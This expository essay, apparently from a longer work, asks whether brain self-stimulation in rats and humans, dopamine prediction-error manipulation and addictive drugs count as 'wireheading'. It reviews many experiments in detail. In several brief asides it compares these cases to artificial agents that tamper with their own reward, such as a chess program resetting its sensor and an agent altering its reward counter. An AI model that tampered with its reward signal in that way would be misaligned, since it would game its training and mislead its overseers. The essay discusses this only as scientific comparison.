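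Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may be unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mouse learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it. Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. The signal makes the animal more likely to repeat the action.

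Triggering dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually led them to favour that choice. But the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the same stimulation, so they apparently found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it just repeated its own random choices. Adding the signal to an ordinary reward-based learner sped up learning. In the ventral striatum of the same kind of mice, dopamine still behaved like a reward prediction error.

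This complicates the working definition of wireheading, which covers signals that "reward or train" an agent. An animal that could boost dopamine in the tail of its striatum would be raising a signal that trains it. The animal would develop stubborn habits but, as far as anyone can tell, get no reward from the extra dopamine.

### Tampering with a learning signal

Even if the prediction-error account is right, interfering with the error can mean quite different things. Suppose that pressing a lever always earns a reward of 1, that nothing of value follows, so V(next) is 0, and that the learning rate is 0.1. An animal that starts with no expectations has an error of 1 on its first press, which raises its estimate to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which raises the estimate to 0.19. After enough presses the estimate settles at 1, and someone then interferes with the error.

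An experimenter might add 0.5 to every error. The error on each press becomes 1 + 0.5 − V, the same error the animal would compute if the reward were 1.5. The value V climbs to 1.5 and stops there, because the error without the addition is then −0.5, which the added 0.5 cancels. Nobody could tell from the animal's learning alone whether the experimenter had changed the error or increased the reward.

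Alternatively, they might hold the error at 0.5 whatever the animal expects. Its value estimate then rises by 0.05 with every press and never settles. No fixed reward could have this effect, since the reward would have to stay 0.5 ahead of an expectation that keeps growing. (The neuroscientist David Redish built a model of addiction on an error that expectation cannot cancel.)

Or they might leave the error alone and overwrite the value estimate with 10. The lever still gives a reward of 1, so the next error is 1 − 10 = −9, and the estimate falls to 9.1. Further presses bring it back towards 1.

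| Presses after the interference begins | Value if 0.5 is added to every error | Value if the error is held at 0.5 | Value after one overwrite with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 9.10 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 4.14 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

Adding to the error and holding it fixed have identical effects on the first press and fairly similar effects after ten, so an experiment would have to run for much longer to distinguish them clearly. Overwriting the value has a different effect from the start, but an observer would have to measure the estimate to see this, because all three animals are keen to press the lever.

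The correction after an overwrite also depends on whether the animal keeps pressing the lever. An estimate of 10 gets corrected because it leads the animal to press. If someone instead overwrote the estimate with −10, the animal might avoid the lever and never learn that pressing it still gives a reward of 1.

"Tampering with the learning signal" can therefore mean inflating the error, fixing it so that expectation can't cancel it, or replacing the estimate that the error is supposed to correct. The working definition handles the last of these badly. An animal that overwrote its estimate with 10 would pursue the lever more eagerly, but its reward would not rise, and its prediction errors would turn sharply negative. Because the animal has raised no signal that rewards or trains it, the definition as worded does not count this as wireheading.

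## What did self-stimulation experiments manipulate?

Experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains became famous long before researchers linked dopamine to prediction errors or distinguished wanting from liking. The current might have changed the reward the rat sensed, its prediction errors, how much it wanted the next pulse, or how much pleasure it felt. We cannot tell which from the lever pressing alone.

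Researchers call the method intracranial self-stimulation. An animal or person triggers stimulation of their own brain through an implanted device.

### Electric current

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) was the first report of self-stimulation. Olds and Milner found the effect by accident while looking for the brain systems that control sleep, according to SimpleStudy's study notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent 75% to 92% of their time pressing a lever when it delivered current, and 6% to 21% when the current was off.

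*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that, without any current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening they could look out of, and then about five times an hour or less. A rewarding electrode raised this to 200 or more an hour. The rate depended heavily on where the electrode was, often reaching around 5,000 an hour at the back of the hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11.

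Olds wondered whether being in a small box simply made the rats press compulsively, so he had hungry rats run a maze for either food or current. The first run of the day took the rats running for current over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current since the day before, so they were running because they had learned where to get it, not because of an aftereffect of the last pulse. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to get current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to get food.

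These results show that the current was a strong incentive, but not whether it acted as a reward or added to the prediction error. Olds thought the current excited cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex, and his best evidence came from changing the animals' needs. With some electrodes, rats pressed faster when hungry. One rat pressed three times as often, though only at one level of current. A castrated rat with an electrode in the striatum worked for 15 microamperes when injections had raised its testosterone, but ignored even 55 when its testosterone was low. Across 16 rats, testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the electrodes where hunger increased it.

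Hunger mattered at one electrode and testosterone at another, which is hard to explain if the current acted directly on a single, all-purpose error signal. The pattern fits better with a current that enters earlier, where the brain still handles different rewards separately. In that case, the current would have changed sensed reward, although wanting also rises and falls with bodily needs.

The current's effect on eating makes it more likely that the current increased wanting, at least at some sites. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when experimenters switched on the current also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current were rewarding because it relieved hunger, it should have stopped the rats from eating. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein watched rats' faces during this kind of stimulation.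 The current made the rats eat more but did not increase their liking reactions to sugar, so they apparently wanted food more without enjoying it more.

An animal will even work to raise a signal of need. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice with unlimited food pressed a lever to activate the neurons that normally drive a hungry mouse to eat. Earlier work had found that mice would not work to switch these neurons off. A researcher who saw only the lever pressing might have concluded that the neurons signalled reward.

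### When rats chose current over food

In 1958, Olds described a rat that stimulated itself until it was exhausted, not one that ignored the food beside it and starved to death, as in the popular version of the story. The rat, which had an electrode in its hypothalamus, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have enough after a while. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

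The reports of rats starving come from later experiments that limited when the rats could eat. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats access to food and brain stimulation together for a short period each day. Of ten rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, six spent most of the session stimulating themselves and starved. The other four kept their weight up, as did all the rats with septal electrodes.

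In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested 16 rats with food and, separately, with water. In each test, the rats could get the food or water only during a daily 30-minute session, when one lever delivered it and another delivered current to the brain. Over four days, eight rats almost entirely neglected the food, and the same eight had neglected water. Seven of them had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the midbrain, where the tract's fibres converge. The other eight rats kept eating and drinking, and none of them had an electrode in the tract.

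Rossi and Stutz also tested whether the current removed hunger and thirst. They had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they later played the same pattern of pulses back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not press any less for food or water. They had evidently still been hungry and thirsty when they chose the current, so it was not a false signal that their needs had been met. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the current was a stronger reward than food or water, though they could not separate the strength of the reward from the position of the electrode.

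*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* extends the playback result. Rats whose medial forebrain bundles were stimulated continuously for up to six weeks lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The study presents this as refuting the idea that the rewarding effect of such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But the experimenters delivered the current, so the rats never had to choose between pressing for it and eating. The result shows that the current is compatible with a healthy appetite, but it doesn't show what a rat will do when pressing uses up its only mealtime.

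Rats do not always prefer the current either. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five food-restricted rats repeated choices between a half-second of stimulation in the same tract and one or two sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference. One possible reason is that a five-second pause followed every choice. In the earlier experiments, a rat could take another pulse almost immediately, so stopping to eat meant missing many pulses.

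Without such a time limit, a rat can apparently press a great deal and still stay alive. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. No rat can live for 20 days without water, so this one must also have been drinking.

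Rats therefore starved themselves only when the electrode was well placed, they could get more current immediately, and they had to choose between pressing and eating during the hour or less each day when food was available. They took a large immediate reward and suffered for it later. This is still a striking failure to look after themselves, but it doesn't show that rats with constant access to food would press themselves to death.

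### Firing dopamine neurons alone

An electrode excites every type of cell near its tip, and Olds estimated that the stimulation from his spread at least half a millimetre. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and activate those neurons with light from an implanted optical fibre. Using this method on dopamine neurons should show what the dopamine signal does by itself.

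But it may not explain Olds's results. Drugs and lesions that block dopamine disrupt electrical self-stimulation, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* recounts, but these methods are slow and affect many cells at once. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* concludes that an electrode's rewarding effect can influence behaviour without passing through dopamine neurons. So the rat with the electrode and the mouse with the optical fibre, the first two test cases, may be changing different variables even though both press a lever.

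Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues' *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013) comes closest to testing the prediction error directly. Rats first learned that one cue predicted sugar water. Then a second cue appeared alongside the first, followed by the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about such a redundant cue, an effect psychologists call blocking. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated some rats' dopamine neurons just as the sugar water arrived. When the second cue later appeared alone, these rats looked for sugar water more than rats whose neurons had been stimulated at other times. In another experiment, stimulating the neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive made rats slower to stop seeking it.

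The sugar stayed the same in the blocking test, so the error was most plausibly the variable that changed. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* interprets the results this way and describes a similar effect in monkeys. Monkeys came to prefer a neutral image that preceded juice plus dopamine stimulation over one that preceded juice alone, usually within 20 to 25 repetitions. But an artificial error might teach a rat either that the second cue is good or that it means sugar. The experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* favoured the second interpretation, because the cues did not become valuable.

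Benjamin Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, used no sugar. They turned on a cue and activated the rats' dopamine neurons. When they activated neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that supplies the nucleus accumbens, the rats began to approach the cue and would later work just to switch it on. When they activated neurons in the neighbouring substantia nigra, the cue made the rats move vigorously, but they did not approach it or work for it. Yet rats would work for direct stimulation at either site. Stimulating the ventral tegmental area had made the rats want the cue, while stimulating the substantia nigra had apparently given the cue control over movement. "Raising dopamine" can therefore refer to different interventions, depending on which neurons are stimulated.

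Cues also affect how hard rats work for dopamine itself. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, Wolff and Saunders (2024) found that rats poked their noses into a port much more vigorously when a cue accompanied each burst of stimulation than when the stimulation came alone, even though the extra pokes earned them nothing.

### Punishment and frequency

Vincent Pascoli and colleagues used the same technique in 2015 and 2018 to study when self-stimulation becomes compulsive. Mice learned to press a lever that activated their dopamine neurons, and then some presses also shocked their feet. In the 2018 study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, roughly 60% of the mice kept pressing and the rest largely stopped. The mice that kept pressing had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to the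 upper part of the striatum. Strengthening these connections in mice that had stopped made them press despite the shocks, and weakening them in the others had the opposite effect.

*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports a similar split. For three daily sessions, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock. The mice that kept working despite the shocks and the mice that did not were willing to make a similar number of pokes for a stimulation when the number required kept rising. So raising the signal was enough to make mice work, but something further along the circuit determined whether they would keep working when it hurt.

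In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) studied what rats expect to get when they press for stimulation. They stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for one second at a time, at 20 pulses a second in six rats and 50 in five others. The slower rate resembles a natural prediction error, in which dopamine neurons fire about 10 to 20 times a second, though natural errors are briefer.

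The rats first learned that one sound led to sugar pellets and another to stimulation. They then learned, separately, to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the test, the sounds played while both levers were present, but pressing them delivered nothing. If the sound for pellets makes a rat press the pellet lever in particular, the sound must have brought that specific reward to mind. If the sound only made the rat want rewards more in general, the rat would press both levers more.

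The sound for stimulation at 50 pulses a second sent rats to the stimulation lever, just as the sound for food sent them to the food lever. The sound for stimulation at 20 pulses a second didn't send rats to either lever. These rats had pressed for the slower stimulation when every press earned it, but largely lost interest when it took five or ten presses on average. They kept working for food when it took that many presses.

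The slower stimulation, at 20 pulses a second, was still strong enough to affect learning. When Millard and colleagues repeated the blocking test in nine new rats, it made the rats learn about a cue they would normally have ignored. The experimenters then let some of the rats eat the food that went with that cue and gave them an injection that made them ill. Afterwards these rats responded less to the cue, so they had learned which food it predicted.

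In the same experimental design, slower stimulation acted as an error signal that taught the rats about something else, while faster stimulation acted as a reward in its own right. Both produced about the same number of nerve impulses in the dopamine neurons that Millard and colleagues recorded. Faster stimulation produced more of these impulses at the start of the one-second period and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Food released dopamine for longer than either kind of stimulation.

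Millard and colleagues conclude that high-frequency self-stimulation creates an artificial sensory event, and that studying it reveals little about how prediction errors normally work. Their groups were small, and frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the mice in the superior colliculus study also received 20 pulses a second and endured foot shocks to get them, although that test required them to tolerate pain rather than make extra presses. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, much of the self-stimulation literature concerns a signal that no brain produces on its own.

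### Patients who stimulated themselves

The first newspaper report of Olds and Milner's discovery announced a "pleasure area" in the brain, according to *On the neural computation of utility*, and people kept using the label. Rats cannot tell us whether the stimulation feels pleasant, but a few people have described what they felt.

Starting in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans, in work that later drew severe ethical criticism. His 1963 article *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two men with buttons connected to different electrodes. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button that stimulated the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came. He explained that he was trying to reach it when he pressed the button, sometimes frantically, and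 that failing could be frustrating.

The other man had epilepsy. Some of his electrodes gave him pleasant feelings, but the one he used most was in the thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, and it made him irritable. He said the stimulation almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. If Heath had recorded only the button presses, as researchers do with rats, he would have concluded that this electrode was the most pleasurable.

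Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, took part in a 1972 attempt to change his sexual orientation. He stimulated his septal area up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath reported that B-19 felt intense euphoria. Berridge has questioned whether the published descriptions show great pleasure, since much of what they record is sexual arousal and a strong desire to stimulate himself again.

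*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, a 1986 paper by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, describes the clearest case of compulsion. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it could also produce erotic sensations. Eventually she used it all day at times, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The sensations did not lead to orgasm, and anxiety and intense thirst came with them. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then soon demanded it back.

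All of these people felt something, so they are not examples of pure wanting without any pleasure. But the man with epilepsy preferred an unpleasant stimulation to pleasant ones, and Portenoy's patient kept using a device that she sometimes wanted out of her reach. A definition of wireheading that required pleasure would fit both cases badly. The working definition requires only that someone has raised a signal that rewards or trains them. Applying it takes evidence that the signal did one of these things, and for the thalamus of these two patients, the only evidence was that they kept pressing.

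### Was the animal aiming at the signal?

Experimenters can change an animal's behaviour by driving a signal inside its brain from outside, but it is much less certain that the animal is trying to raise that signal.

Some of the rats clearly anticipated the stimulation. Olds's rats hurried through the maze on their first run of the day, and Millard's rats went to the right lever when they heard the sound for fast stimulation. But this shows only that they sought an event they could recognise. According to *Optoception*, mice can detect artificial activity in their brains and use it as a cue, just as well when the stimulation isn't rewarding. A rat that presses for a recognisable feeling is behaving as it would for sugar. It knows nothing about electrodes, and it need not represent the feeling as something that happens in its reward system. The chess program that plans to reset its sensor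 is different because its plan depends on a model of where its reward comes from.

In two self-stimulation experiments, the animals did not seem to be maximising the signal, which would have meant taking as much stimulation as they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation, but each press on one raised the current a little and each press on the other lowered it. Over sessions of four and six hours, the rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits. They may have been avoiding side effects, since Olds had found that stronger currents in parts of the hypothalamus could spread to cells whose stimulation is punishing. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* used mice in which only dopamine neurons responded to the stimulating light. The mice adjusted their pressing when the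 number of presses per stimulation changed, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady.

Whether a self-stimulating rat is wireheading depends on the definition. Everitt and Hutter's includes accidental wireheading, so a rat could qualify without understanding what its lever does. If wireheading requires an agent to seek control of its own reward, Portenoy's patient is a better example, because she knew the device was stimulating her brain and repeatedly tampered with it to get a stronger current. But even she may have wanted the sensation, and the signal only as a way to get it.

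## Do addictive drugs count as wireheading?

Nearly all addictive drugs raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which is the usual reason for comparing a drug user to a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. But the rat's electrode acts on one spot, while a drug acts wherever the blood carries it to something it can bind to. Cocaine, opioids, nicotine and alcohol also raise dopamine in different ways and have many other effects, so the comparison fits some of them better than others.

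### How each drug reaches dopamine

Cocaine acts on dopamine most directly. A neuron that releases dopamine soon pumps it back in. Cocaine blocks the pumps, so the dopamine stays outside the cell and keeps acting on neighbouring neurons. Redish (2021) explains in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that amphetamine is about as direct because it makes neurons release more dopamine.

Heroin, morphine and other opioids raise dopamine indirectly. Some neurons in the midbrain inhibit dopamine neurons by releasing GABA. Opioids quiet these GABA neurons, so the dopamine neurons release more dopamine. Researchers disagree about how much of an opioid's appeal depends on this. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which rats whose accumbens had lost its dopamine supply did not come to prefer a place where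 they had received morphine. Another study found that dopamine was necessary only in animals already dependent on opioids. Opioids also act on the receptors involved in "liking", so they may produce pleasure without dopamine.

Nicotine imitates acetylcholine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, and excites both the dopamine neurons and the GABA neurons that restrain them. Its net effect varies among dopamine neurons. According to *Nicotine engages a VTA-NAc feedback loop to inhibit amygdala-projecting dopamine neurons* (2025), nicotine activates the dopamine neurons that supply the accumbens and inhibits others that supply the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The first effect is reinforcing, and the second makes animals behave anxiously.

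Alcohol is the least selective of the four. It excites dopamine neurons by blocking a channel through which they leak potassium, but *Multiple Mechanisms of Dopamine Modulation of Neuronal Excitability and Neurotransmission* (2026) notes that alcohol also inhibits a common type of receptor throughout the brain.

Some later effects of these drugs are more alike. In *Cocaine and Morphine Converge to Disrupt Chloride Homeostasis* (2025), GABA neurons in rats' midbrains responded differently to inhibition 12 to 15 hours after one dose of either drug. Blocking certain dopamine receptors beforehand prevented the change with both drugs.

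Addictive drugs differ in how well they fit the narrower definitions of wireheading. If the word means interfering with a signal on its way into the learning process, cocaine is a good candidate, because it acts where dopamine passes from one neuron to the next. Opioids and nicotine instead change the activity of the neurons that send the signal. Alcohol has so many effects at once that it is hard to say which one a drinker is after.

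### An error that expectation cannot cancel

Redish had proposed the best-known mathematical account of drugs as interference with a learning signal in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). A fully predicted reward normally produces no prediction error, but a drug that releases dopamine chemically should produce one however well the animal predicted it. Leaving out Redish's treatment of delays, the error becomes

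error = max[r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D]

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. The formula takes the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error can never fall below D.

Without that lower limit, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward. One of Redish's simulations gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing of value afterwards, the estimated value of taking the drug reaches 1 after about 36 doses. From then on, the error stays at 0.025 and each dose adds 0.0025, so the estimate rises by 1 every 400 doses. The estimate for an equally large natural reward would level off at 1. Drug use therefore looks different from the pursuit of other rewards only after many doses.

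Redish did not believe that the value really grows forever, because the brain adapts to drugs. In another version of the model, he reduced dopamine's effect by 1% with each dose. The simulated agents behaved much the same, but their value estimates stayed finite.

The model explains why drug users respond to prices, though less than buyers of other things do. When the cost rose in the simulations, drug use fell about half as steeply as the pursuit of natural rewards. The model also predicts that a large enough alternative reward can compete with a drug, but less effectively for experienced users.

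A riskier prediction is that addictive drugs should not produce blocking, the failure to learn about a redundant cue. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a reward, and an experimenter then adds a light. With sugar, the prediction error would be zero and the rat would learn nothing about the light, but with cocaine the error is still at least D, so the light should gain value every time it appears.

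### What happened to the forecast

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found that blocking occurred normally. The result counts heavily against Redish's model because he based it on assumptions about cocaine in particular.

In a second test of the model, Marks and colleagues (2010) taught rats that two levers delivered the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose adds to the error. Again, the results did not fit the prediction, as Redish acknowledges in his 2021 chapter.

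Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested nicotine in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*. They thought it might prevent blocking, which cocaine had not done, because nicotine increases the bursts of firing that seem to carry prediction errors, whereas cocaine leaves more dopamine outside the cells but slows the neurons' firing. They gave rats either food or nicotine, and later measured the share of lever presses that went to the lever that switched on the second cue. A share of 0.5 meant that the rats had no preference for the cue. With food, the share was 0.69 for rats that had learned about the cue without a competitor and 0.59 for rats in the blocking condition. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57.

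Blocking seems to have disappeared with nicotine, but neither nicotine group had clearly learned about the second cue, so there was little learning to block. Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats in the blocking condition that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats did respond to the second cue, with a share of 0.74, compared with 0.91 for the first. The difference was not significant, but with only seven rats, that is weak evidence that they responded equally to both cues.

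Redish interprets this result as support for the model in a vulnerable minority. The chapter says that high responders showed blocking for food but not for nicotine. These were different rats, because each rat received only one of the two rewards. Some drugs may still give some animals an uncancellable error, but the experiments don't support this as a general description of what drugs do.

*Disordered gambling* (2014) points out another problem with the model, which seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, even though people also become addicted to gambling. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, including excess dopamine, mistaken beliefs, habits that form too fast and a strong preference for immediate rewards.

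### Cocaine as a need

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, propose that a rat takes cocaine for roughly the same reason it eats, to bring an internal state back to a preferred level. They suggest that this state is the background level of dopamine in the striatum, or the effect of that dopamine on other neurons. Cocaine is rewarding because it moves this state toward the preferred level. Repeated use slowly raises the preferred level, so the rat needs more cocaine to reach it, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

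This explains a well-established pattern. Rats that can take cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake low and steady, while rats that can take it for six hours take more and more, eventually reaching a rate 200% higher. In the model, the preferred level recovers before the next day's session after one hour of use, but not after six.

Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction. Earlier models assumed that a rat takes another dose as soon as its drug level drops below the preferred one. In theirs, the rat waits until the level is low enough that the next dose will carry it past the target, so it lets the level fall further when doses are large. If experimenters secretly reduce the dose, the next press leaves the rat well short of the target, and it should press several times in quick succession. Keramati and colleagues cut the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg partway through a session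 with 21 rats. As predicted, the first two gaps between doses after the cut were shorter than the later ones.

In this account, cocaine falsely satisfies a need, much like the button that let Metoyer's agent reset its needs to zero. But the rat stops when it has had enough. It is regulating a signal, whereas an agent trying to maximise it would take another dose whenever it could. As a compromise, Redish suggests that regulation describes most animals that take drugs and runaway value describes the few that become addicted.

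According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it. This increases "wanting", so a person can crave the drug more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less. Redish's 2004 paper compares wanting to the learned value of a state the agent can reach, which makes the two theories partly compatible. But his simulated agents became compulsive without sensitisation, because they kept learning from the extra prediction error the drug produced.

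The three accounts differ on what an addictive drug changes. In Redish's account, the drug alters the signal that trains the animal, and in Keramati and colleagues' account, it alters the internal state from which the animal computes reward. In the incentive sensitisation account, the user mainly acquires a stronger desire, which is neither a reward nor a training signal. If this last account is right, the working definition may fit the start of drug use better than the addiction that follows.

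### Sweet water, company and money

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats eight choices a day between an injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats tried the lever for each option twice beforehand, so they knew what both delivered. About 94% of them preferred the saccharin, and this preference appeared by the second day. If the drug simply took over the reward system, the rats should have chosen it over everything else.

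The rats still preferred saccharin when the cocaine dose was raised sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They also preferred it after three weeks of taking cocaine for six hours a day, during which their intake more than tripled. Their preference persisted even though cocaine made them move around more after repeated doses, a standard sign of sensitisation. This shows that a sensitised animal can readily choose something else over the drug. It doesn't refute Robinson and Berridge, because a stronger effect on movement may not mean stronger wanting.

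Saccharin is an artificial sweetener, one of the nine test cases, so the rats were arguably choosing one false reward over another. But rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine, which suggests they were choosing sweetness, whether it came from sugar or a substitute.

How much a rat values cocaine also depends on the test. According to Redish, when each successive reward requires more lever presses, rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin, even if the same rats choose saccharin when both are available. He thinks the two tests probably engage different decision systems, one based on habit and one on planning, which value cocaine differently. If so, the drug may have taken over valuation in only one of these systems.

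Experimenters can also reverse the preference for sweetness. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), they increased the work required for sweet water, to as much as 16 times that for cocaine, until the rats chose cocaine instead. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025) concludes that rats have a strong drive for non-drug rewards, but that changing the conditions of the choice can offset it.

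Many rats give up drugs for company too. Venniro and colleagues let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door to a fellow rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. These rats did not show the usual increase in craving during abstinence, but rats whose drug the experimenters had simply taken away did. The original paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), adds that company protected the rats less when it was delayed or came with a punishment.

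Social contact and drugs compete within the same reward system. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reports that rats would work for artificial stimulation of the neurons that social contact had activated. So a rat that chooses a companion over a drug is still following its reward signals, but those signals come from contact with another rat.

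People also respond to alternatives. In research cited in Redish's 2004 paper, people choosing between cocaine and money took less cocaine as the amount of money grew. Some treatment programmes use this effect by paying patients, often in vouchers, when drug tests show they have abstained. The payments help many patients but not all, as Redish's model would predict. *What does a dollar mean to you* (2025) proposes combining payments with rewards that matter personally to each patient, partly because of the experiments on social choice.

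The body's appetite system also affects how strongly a drug motivates behavior. *Tirzepatide attenuates mesolimbic cocaine-evoked dopamine levels* (2026) reports that tirzepatide, a diabetes and obesity medicine that imitates two gut hormones, reduced cocaine-taking and cocaine's effect on dopamine in male rodents.

### Tampering or just a strong reward?

The choice experiments are the best evidence against the popular belief that addictive drugs override every other motive. They are weaker evidence against calling drug use wireheading, because none of the definitions considered so far requires the captured signal to override all other motives. Suppose an artificial agent can earn a reward of 0.5 by doing its task or 0.3 by altering its own reward counter. It will usually do the task, but if it alters the counter when the task is unavailable, it has still tampered with its reward.

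Majha and colleagues' simulated agents received an enormous reward for tampering, but neurons have a maximum firing rate, and the brain compensates for chemicals that flood it. Drugs therefore compete with other rewards, and sometimes complement them. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (2025) describes a rat that could work for cocaine or for a break from a task in which it had to avoid something unpleasant. When the relative amount of work required for each changed fourfold, the rat worked harder for whichever now required more, and so kept getting both in the same proportions.

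Crowding out works better as a measure of how severe the wireheading is. It distinguishes addiction, which only a minority of users develop, from other drug use, but it doesn't show whether an occasional user has bypassed anything.

The case for counting drugs as wireheading rests on that bypass. Cocaine raises dopamine even when the user has found no food, water, company or anything else that dopamine normally responds to, whereas saccharin acts through a working sense of taste. Human users also tend to know that the drug changes how they feel by acting on their brains, so they resemble the chess program that resets its sensor more than the rat at the lever does.

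One argument against counting drug use as wireheading is that the user may want something other than the reward signal itself. Redish mentions a teenager who starts smoking because he wrongly thinks it will attract girls. He is mistaken about the world, not tampering with a signal, although the nicotine may later give him another reason to smoke. People also drink to be sociable and take opioids to relieve pain. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) argues more generally that models of addiction, including those based on prediction errors, may match addicts' experience very poorly.

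The other argument is that nobody has shown exactly which signal the drugs capture. This is a good reason to doubt Redish's model of cocaine, but it casts less doubt on whether cocaine captures any signal at all. The working definition requires only a signal that rewards or trains the user, and rats will work for cocaine when no sweet water is available. Cocaine taken for its effects is therefore the clearest case of the four. Opioids are nearly as clear if pleasure counts as a reward signal, and less clear if only dopamine does. For nicotine and especially alcohol, the answer depends much more on why the person uses the drug.

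### Dopamine medication and the question of intent

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, mostly those that help control movement. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop new compulsions. Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found that 13.6% had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating. The figure was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. A survey like this can't prove the drugs were responsible, but the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce or stop the agonist.

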